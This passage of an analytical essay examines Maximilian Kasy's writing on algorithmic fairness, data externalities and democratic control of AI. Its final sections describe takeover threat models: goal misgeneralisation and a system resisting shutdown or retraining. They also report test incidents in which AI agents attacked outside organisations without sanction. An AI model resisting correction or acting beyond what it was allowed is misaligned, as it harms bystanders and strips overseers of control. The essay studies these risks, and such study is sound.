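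He presented job matching as a mild version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips wipes out humanity because people might switch it off. In 2019 Kasy thought that less dramatic variants of this danger were already real, and that the many people who dismissed the story because no existing system could do this were missing the point.

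The essay also used an argument about fairness that Kasy had made a month earlier in *The Politics of Machine Learning, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019). An algorithm may repeat past prejudice because its predictions are wrong. If the predictions are right, it may still use race or sex directly. If the law forbids that, it can infer them from other data. Even if it treats groups equally, it may treat people within each group very differently. Kasy proposed asking instead how the algorithm affects inequality in society as a whole.

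### Predictive parity and its limits

He turned that question into a formal argument with Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist then at Harvard. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020), which appeared at a computer science conference in 2021, considers a decision-maker such as an employer, a court or a university. It makes a yes-or-no decision W about each person (1 for yes, 0 for no). M is the person's "merit", which is whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, and c is the cost of a yes. The decision-maker wants to maximise the average of W × (M − c). It can't observe M, so it predicts M from recorded characteristics and says yes when the prediction exceeds c.

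Predictive parity is a fairness standard under which the people selected have the same average merit in every group. With A marking group membership, it requires that

E[M | W = 1, A = 1] = E[M | W = 1, A = 0],

where E stands for an average and the conditions after the bar say whom to include in it. Economists had long used the same equation to test for prejudice. If police find drugs in a larger share of the white drivers' cars they search than of the Black drivers' cars, they may be searching Black drivers on weaker grounds.

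Suppose 200 people, in two groups of 100, apply for 80 jobs, and 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second would be productive. An employer who can't tell them apart holds a lottery and hires 40 from each group. On average, 24 of the first group's hires (60%) and 8 of the second's (20%) are productive, so the lottery violates predictive parity. The employer then buys software that predicts productivity perfectly, and hires the 60 productive people from the first group and the 20 from the second. Predictive parity now holds because everyone hired is productive, but the second group's share of the jobs has fallen from half to a quarter.

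Kasy and Abebe's own example starts with an employer who hires everyone, because the average worker in each group is worth more than the wage. With the numbers above, an employer who then became able to predict merit perfectly would put 120 of the 200 people out of work and become "fair". Whenever merit is a yes-or-no matter and the employer can predict it perfectly, a profit-maximising employer automatically satisfies predictive parity. Under this standard, any inequality that merit justifies is acceptable, wherever the differences in merit came from, and the decision-maker defines merit.

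But the software also has a benefit, since in the lottery version it raises the number of productive people hired from 32 to 80. If the jobs are in nursing, patients gain a great deal. Kasy and Abebe's measures of welfare and inequality cover only the outcomes of the people subject to the decisions or of a wider population that an auditor picks, and none of their examples include patients.

Predictive parity also covers only what happens inside the algorithm. Kasy and Abebe show why this matters with the example of an employer who receives a subsidy for hiring from a disadvantaged group. There are 400 people, half of them in that group, and half of each group is productive. Members of the disadvantaged group start with no income, members of the other group start with an income of 1, and a job adds 1. With the subsidy, the employer hires all 200 disadvantaged people and the 100 productive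 people from the other group. This violates parity, but 300 people end up with an income of 1 and 100 with an income of 2. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and parity holds, but 100 people end up with no income.

The third limit is that the standard ignores inequality within groups. In another of their examples, a parity rule leads the employer to reject the less productive half of one group, even though hiring them would be profitable. Incomes within that group go from 2 and 3 to 1 and 3. The gap between the two groups' average incomes stays at 0.25 but changes direction. The example depends on how the employer complies. Hiring every applicant would also satisfy parity and would reduce inequality, but it would earn about 1.5% less profit than rejecting some.

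### Inequality and power as alternatives

As one alternative, Kasy and Abebe propose measuring an algorithm's causal effect on inequality or welfare. They separate merit from the outcome Y that matters to the person, such as income or time in jail, and compare what Y would be after a yes and after a no. The effect of a small change to the algorithm on social welfare is the average across people of the change in their chance of a yes, times the gain a yes would bring them, times their welfare weight. An auditor can calculate the effect on predictive parity in the same way and see where it conflicts with the effect on welfare. For example, hiring another worker of below-average merit from a poor group may raise welfare but lowers the average merit of the people hired from that group.

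They tried this on COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending that became notorious after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in it in 2016. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point. The other perfectly predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

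| Scoring | Reoffended, among those scored above 4 (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread of the middle half of jail times (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 |
| Actual COMPAS scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves with each row. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality also increases with each row, both between and within racial groups, but the table only partly supports this. Going from adjusted to actual scores nearly doubles the racial gap in jail time, from 12 days to 23, but barely changes the overall spread. Perfect prediction more than doubles the spread but leaves the racial gap unchanged. The adjustment is not an obvious improvement in welfare either, since about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap comes from keeping white defendants in jail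 longer, and average jail time rises slightly. All these figures assume that nothing missing from the data affects both the scores and time in jail, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

Their other alternative is to ask who has power over the algorithm. They suggest that one way to measure this is to work backwards from decisions to the welfare weights that would justify them. Suppose an agency offers training that costs £100 a place. It accepts Anna, who would gain £200, and rejects Ben, who would gain £400. If the agency were maximising social welfare, a pound to Anna would have to count for more than 50p of public money and a pound to Ben for less than 25p. Kasy and Abebe interpret such weights as a measure of people's effective social power. However, an agency that had misjudged how much Ben would gain could make the same decision. The weights show whom the decisions favour,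 but explaining why requires other evidence.

### Fairness standards and discrimination law

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) made the case against fairness standards more bluntly. He began with two invented scenarios. In one, a company uses software to promote the employees who will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the software is unbiased, since it maximises profits as intended. In the other scenario, a university predicts applicants' grades and sets different cut-offs for different demographic groups, to partly offset the low number of minority students. A rejected white applicant complains, and an auditor finds the system biased because it treats people with the same predicted grades differently.

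Kasy thinks both experts have mistaken the decision-maker's interests for a standard of justice. He would ask instead what promotion or admission does for the people concerned, and give more weight to those who are worse off. An obvious objection is that imposing fairness often costs firms money, and researchers have proved that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. If fairness were only profit maximisation, these conflicts should not exist. Kasy replies with a theorem showing that as decisions approach those of an employer with perfect information, error rates approach zero in every group, so they also become equal and the conflicts disappear.

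The theorem is correct, but real predictions are rarely that good. Suppose qualified members of one group make up a quarter of all applicants. If 2% of all decisions are wrong and every error is a rejection of one of these people, 8% of them are wrongly rejected, while nobody in the other group is. If 20% of decisions are wrong, as many as 80% of these people can be wrongly rejected. Kasy's review gives an example of an employer who makes the best possible use of the data and still violates predictive parity. A test identifies half of each group as worth hiring, but all of those it picks in one group are productive and only three-quarters in the other. So an imperfectly informed employer can maximise profits and still violate a fairness criterion, and the criterion then offers protection that profit-seeking does not.

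Discrimination law provides the best argument for keeping these standards. A rejected applicant can challenge one employer using that employer's records, and a court can rule without first agreeing on how much each person's welfare should count. The kind of audit Kasy wants requires welfare weights, a choice of population and estimates of causal effects. Those estimates are impossible if the algorithm always makes the same decision about people with the same recorded characteristics, because nobody can observe how the opposite decision would have affected them. Fairness tests also catch errors that help nobody. Kasy cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used health costs to predict who needed care. Because costs depend on income and insurance as well as illness, the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

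Part of the law also falls outside his main criticism. American courts and regulators often treat a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of another's as a sign of discrimination, whatever the merit of the people selected. In the hiring example, perfect prediction produces rates of 20% and 60%, a ratio of one-third, so the software would fail this test. Kasy accepts that the standard does not encode profits, and places it between merit-based fairness and equal welfare. But an employer can defend such a gap as a business necessity, and software that predicted productivity perfectly would make that defence much easier. His criticism of merit therefore still applies to the defence.

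Kasy regards bias as one of several ways algorithms can create inequality, and he does not want to stop studying it. Another is software that learns which workers find it hard to move and offers them lower pay. He deliberately leaves legal strategy aside. His argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a passed fairness test as proof that an algorithm is harmless, but a much weaker reason to abandon the tests. A court could apply them while legislators considered the wider effects on inequality.

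### Who sets the objective

Measuring an algorithm's effects doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Kasy and Abebe had raised the question of control in their paper, and in 2021 they titled their response to the economist Daron Acemoglu in Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* forum "The Means of Prediction", adapting Karl Marx's "means of production". In *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, slides for another discussion of Acemoglu's work, Kasy (2022) asked who chooses the objective and who controls the data, hardware and software.

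He developed these questions into a long chapter, *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024), first released as a working paper in April 2023. Much of the writing on AI ethics at the time appealed to the consciences of engineers and managers. Kasy doubted that this could achieve much, because a company that maximises profit will act on ethical concerns only when doing so is profitable. He looked instead to people outside the companies who could change what is profitable, including workers who can strike, consumers who can boycott, journalists, courts and legislators. He also argued that people are entitled to a say in decisions that shape their lives, whether or not this leads to better results.

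In the chapter, Kasy returned to the paperclip story but now wrote that such scenarios "might not be our most immediate concern", and he said in a footnote that he would not discuss AI that rapidly improves itself. AI researchers call the gap between a system's objective and what people want the problem of value alignment. Kasy argued that this problem is often a conflict between people. If a social network's algorithm maximises clicks on advertisements and harms teenagers' mental health, it may be doing exactly what the company wants while failing to serve the interests of people outside the company.

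He also identified a problem that can arise without conflicting interests. Any algorithm neglects what nobody can measure, and the better it maximises, the more damage this can do. Economists know the problem from schools, where paying teachers according to test scores leads them to teach to the test. One proposed remedy in AI is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. Kasy replied that this can adjust the weights on things the system measures but can't add things it doesn't measure.

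Democratic control would address the conflict of interest but not the measurement problem. An elected council that told an employment agency to maximise placements would push the engineer into the warehouse just as a private owner would. The Jordan experiment had the same problem, since its six-week target missed most of the benefit. Kasy answers that in many settings people may need to refrain from using powerful optimising algorithms at all, so democratic control would have to include the right to refuse them.

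In the July 2019 article in Phenomenal World, Kasy suggested that people might own the data about themselves and rent them out, though he doubted that this would solve everything. By 2022 he had come to think that individual ownership could not prevent the main harms. His argument uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes what anyone can learn from a database. Formally, the change can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), which is an increase of at most about 10.5% if ε is 0.1. Machine learning can work almost as well under this guarantee, because it relies on patterns across many people and depends little on any single record.

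Suppose a health insurer offers each customer £20 for their medical records under such a guarantee, and uses the records to learn which publicly known traits predict a disease. It then raises premiums by £50 for everyone with those traits. One person's refusal would barely change the premiums, so each customer does better by taking the £20. Yet those with the traits end up £30 worse off than if everyone had refused. Kasy concluded that the people affected by such patterns must decide together which data others may collect. He left open which institutions should make those decisions and how to determine who is affected.

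## The Means of Prediction and its reception, 2025 to 2026

Kasy developed these ideas into a book for general readers, *The Means of Prediction: How AI Really Works (and Who Benefits)*. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy 2026), a policy brief that expands on the argument, gives the book's publication date as October 2025, while the bookseller Porchlight Books lists it as 4 November. The Oxford Department of Economics' announcement of the book also refers readers to his *New York Times* essay of 2 November, "How A.I. Can Use Your Personal Data to Hurt Your Neighbor". Suhrkamp published a German translation in 2026, which Hauser reviewed that August in the economics magazine *Surplus* (*Oxford-Ökonom*, 2026).

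### From objectives to inputs

In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) again defines AI as the automated pursuit of a measurable objective and asks who chooses it. Most modern AI relies on prediction, which on a large scale requires data, computing power, expertise and energy. Kasy calls these inputs the means of prediction and argues that whoever controls them picks the objective. In a capitalist economy, profit-seeking companies usually control them, and their interests may conflict with social welfare. He concludes that the people affected by an algorithm's decisions should share control over its objective.

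Much of this was already in his 2024 chapter. The book adds an explanation of machine learning without mathematics, because Kasy thinks technology companies benefit when the public believes AI is too complicated to discuss. He told Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that people need to know that Facebook's feed maximises clicks on advertisements in order to debate it, and that the design of the neural network matters much less. *Nature*'s reviewer liked this side of the book. In the passages quoted in Briefly's *AI can supercharge inequality*, the reviewer calls it an introductory crash course and endorses teaching people enough to tell real progress from corporate spin.

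Kasy's 2026 brief explains why so few companies control the inputs. A model's prediction errors come partly from mistaking chance for a pattern, which more data reduces, and partly from being too simple, which a larger model reduces at the cost of more computing. The brief cites a formula that Google DeepMind researchers estimated for language models in 2022. It has the form

prediction loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28,

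where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. Halving the second term takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. Companies that believed such formulas concluded that they could lead the industry only by spending enormous sums, and universities could not keep up.

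Kasy also expected a shortage of new text to limit further progress. He recognised that some fields escape this limit, as when computers mastered Go by playing against themselves. Mathematics and programming are similar, because computers can check many answers and so help produce new training data. AI progressed rapidly in both during 2026. His argument is more convincing where nobody can generate more data. Economists have only one American recovery from the 2008 financial crisis to learn from, however good their algorithms are.

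Language models fit his definition less neatly than advertising does. During training they maximise a mixture of success at predicting the next word and high ratings from human judges. Kasy thinks owners' values enter mainly through the ratings. His example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which he says became a regular source of far-right and antisemitic posts.

Controlling the inputs is less closely tied to choosing the objective outside the technology industry. A police force can buy predictive software and decide how to use it without owning a data centre. Kasy allows for this by adding that, more generally, people with social power set AI's objectives. But the police had that power before they used algorithms, so control of the means of prediction does not explain it.

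### How one person's data affects another

Kasy had argued since 2022 that individual ownership of data cannot prevent the main harms of machine learning. He illustrates this in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* with a hypothetical group of 1,000 job seekers, 300 of whom will one day care for children or elderly relatives. Employers would rather not hire those 300, so people keep their plans to themselves. A data company then runs a survey protected by differential privacy, so everybody answers honestly. The survey shows that 240 of the 400 people with certain publicly visible traits expect to become carers, compared with 60 of the other 600.

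An employer who learns this can reject all 400, including 160 people who will never have care duties and anyone with those traits who refused the survey. Like the health insurer's customers, the job seekers harmed one another by sharing their data. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality. Differential privacy removes people's individual reasons to withhold their data, which can make the group worse off. Kasy compares it to subsidising carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change. The problem doesn't arise when an office applies a fixed rule to each person's own file, because then nobody's data affects anyone else.

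In his interview with Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy pointed out that a model that predicts cancer could help an insurer exclude people or help a doctor treat them early. He therefore wants the people concerned to control both what data others collect and how they use it.

This is a strong argument against relying on individual consent, which Kasy takes to be the basis of the European Union's data protection law. It gives less support to his further claim that only democratic control by those people will work. Just as governments can tax or cap carbon emissions, a legislature could forbid insurers to base premiums on predicted illness, whatever data they hold. Kasy considers such laws useful, but to justify going beyond them he needs his earlier argument that people have a right to a say regardless of the results.

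### Enclosure and corporate power

Kasy compares the collection of training data to the enclosure of common land in England, which turned shared fields into private property. In his Stone Center interview he used Marx's term "primitive accumulation", meaning the acquisition of capital outside the market. Companies trained language models on encyclopaedia entries, scientific papers and journalism written by many people, and took control of the result. The comparison is imperfect, because villagers shut out of a common lost their grazing, while anyone can still read Wikipedia. But writers and illustrators may lose their income if a model trained on their work competes with them.

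Much of Kasy's case could apply to any powerful company. Tobacco firms, for example, also own what they need for production and profit at other people's expense. His best answer to this objection is the data externality. In *Book review* (2026), a review of Joshua Gans's textbook *Microeconomics of AI*, Kasy argued that this externality is inherent in machine learning because machine learning consists of finding patterns across people. He regards the mathematical results on differential privacy as proof of this.

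Other parts of Kasy's case have little to do with AI. He argues that social networks keep users by preventing them from reaching friends on rival networks, although phone companies have long connected calls to one another's customers. This is a problem for competition policy, and it would remain if the networks dropped their algorithms and showed all posts in chronological order.

### Disclosure and citizens' councils

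The book's "agents of change" are people who could push AI's objectives towards social welfare. They are much the same groups as in the 2024 chapter, from gig workers to judges, and Kasy adds that they need suitable interests and values as well as leverage over company profits. He also thinks popular stories discourage them from acting. His slides, also titled *The Means of Prediction* (Kasy, 2025), list four: that the conflict is between humans and machines, that AI will improve itself without human choices, that only experts can understand it, and that China will build it if the West does not.

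In the longer term Kasy wants two changes in the law. The first would make anyone who runs an automated decision system disclose its objective, much as companies publish their accounts. Facebook would have to state that it maximises clicks on advertisements, and the American immigration authorities might have to state that they maximise deportations. The second would give those affected a say in the objective. He would prefer to do this through a citizens' council, whose members are chosen by lot, paid for their time and given access to experts. In his version, its decisions would be binding.

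Kasy told Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that democratic control does not require state ownership of companies like X or OpenAI, and that it can start small, with a school board, the users of a platform or ten colleagues deciding how AI should change their jobs. He told the Stone Center that local questions like these are also less partisan than national ones.

He cites Ireland as a precedent, where about 100 randomly selected people met for a year to discuss subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and recommended more liberal laws. This is good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate on divisive questions. But the Irish councils made recommendations, and giving a council binding power over a company's product would be a much larger step. The local examples also fit awkwardly with the book's main argument. Ten colleagues can decide how to use a language model, but they don't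 control the data or computing power behind it, and the model's owner can change it without asking them. Kasy acknowledges that he offers no detailed blueprint for the institutions he wants.

Reviewers on the left welcomed the book but differed over its account of power. In Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), Giorgos Galanis presented it as a theory of class, in which algorithms serve technology owners at the expense of workers. De Gruyter Brill's page for the book quotes his description of AI as "an instrument of class power that can be retooled for collective ends". Kasy's own position is less tied to class. Some of his main examples, including predictive policing and the selection of bombing targets in Gaza, concern governments, and he wants different groups to decide in different settings.

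Hauser praised the book's methodical clarity but judged that it does not fully deliver the critique of power it promises. One difficulty for any such critique is that people may have leverage they cannot use. Kasy includes consumers among his agents of change, but his account of social networks shows why a boycott is hard to organise, since anyone who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays.

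### Knowing the objective and knowing the system

Juncheng Tao, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, questioned how much disclosure would achieve. In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) argues that knowing a complex system's objective may not be enough to know what it has learned to do. A model trained to predict exam results may rely on an unnoticed, misleading correlation. Publishing all its code and parameters would not necessarily help, because people cannot read an explanation from billions of numbers.

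Kasy distinguishes three kinds of explanation of AI systems. Engineers want to know how a network turns inputs into outputs, and rejected job applicants want to know why they were rejected. The public needs to know what the system maximises, which actions it can choose from and what information it uses. Kasy considers this last kind the most important for democratic control and the easiest to provide. Spring Magazine, a left-wing Canadian publication, called his treatment of explanation the book's greatest contribution to progressive movements.

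But the engineers' question matters to the public too. Kasy told Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that engineers study a network partly to find out whether it is doing what they want, and he called that kind of understanding very much an open problem. A citizens' council that voted for a new objective would need the same assurance to know whether its decision had taken effect. The difficulty is greatest with chatbots. A company could truthfully disclose that its chatbot learned to predict text and earn high ratings, and the public would still know little about how it behaves.

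Tao also objects that the book concentrates on systems that make predictions for a defined decision, such as whom to hire. Systems that generate text and images can change how citizens form their opinions, through personalised misinformation or artificial companionship. In his brief, published a few months before this review, Kasy discusses language models at length and warns that social media algorithms can undermine public deliberation. But his remedy depends on that deliberation, which Tao argues needs protection before it can control anything.

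### Goals that nobody chose

In 2019 Kasy criticised people who dismissed the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, but by November 2025 he was dismissing such stories himself. When the Stone Center asked whether there was any chance of facing something like HAL or Skynet, the murderous computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, he said he didn't think so, because AI is built on optimisation and "it's all about a number that some human picks". He added that stories of an autonomous takeover serve certain interests by hiding the people in charge.

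A machine could take over even if a human picks the number it maximizes. In the paperclip story, a human picks the number, and the disaster happens because the machine maximizes it so effectively. In 2019, Kasy saw a milder form of this danger in job-matching software.

Kasy rejected the takeover scenario again in his January 2026 brief, on different grounds. He argues that "boomers", who expect AI to solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone, make the same mistakes. Both, he writes, treat AI's arrival as inevitable and intelligence as one-dimensional, and assume that AI will improve itself exponentially once it passes a human threshold. Some people who fear a takeover believe all this, but people can fear a takeover without believing it. Campaigners for a halt to AI development evidently think that people can stop it. A system that was exceptionally good at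 hacking and persuasion could also be dangerous even if it was poor at other things.

Some safety researchers argue that training can give a system a goal that nobody picked. Suppose a company trains a robot to find the exit from a maze, and the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze. A robot that has learned to look for exits will get the same score as one that has learned to go to the top right. If the company puts the second robot in a maze with the exit elsewhere, the robot will still navigate well, but to the top right corner instead of the exit. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it is one of several such failures that Tao mentions.

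In Kasy's own field, this is a failure of identification, because the training data are consistent with both goals and more mazes of the same kind will not distinguish them. A human chose the score, but the score did not determine which goal the robot learned. If a much more capable system acquired the wrong goal this way, it might resist being switched off or retrained, since either would stop it from reaching that goal. Kasy could reply that people chose the mazes and decided when to release the robot. That is a good reason to ask who makes those decisions, but it does not mean anyone wanted the result.

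Other arguments for large-scale danger do not assume that AI will rebel. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible. Kasy's question about who controls AI applies directly to this danger. It applies less well to one that the safety researcher David Krueger describes in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, where competition pushes AI towards outcomes that are in nobody's particular interest, so no winner's objective explains what happens.

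In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on another company during a cybersecurity test. Kasy could point out that people designed the test, chose how to score it and exposed outsiders to risk. Researchers who worry about a takeover could answer that nobody chose the attack and that it did not serve OpenAI's interests. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, describes a similar finding by the UK AI Security Institute, whose agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge.

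Neither incident was a takeover, but they don't fit the book's main claim that when AI harms people, it is usually doing what its controllers want. Here the controllers did not get what they wanted. Kasy's 2019 warning about systems that pursue an objective too single-mindedly fits these incidents better than his 2025 assurance that the technology doesn't work that way.
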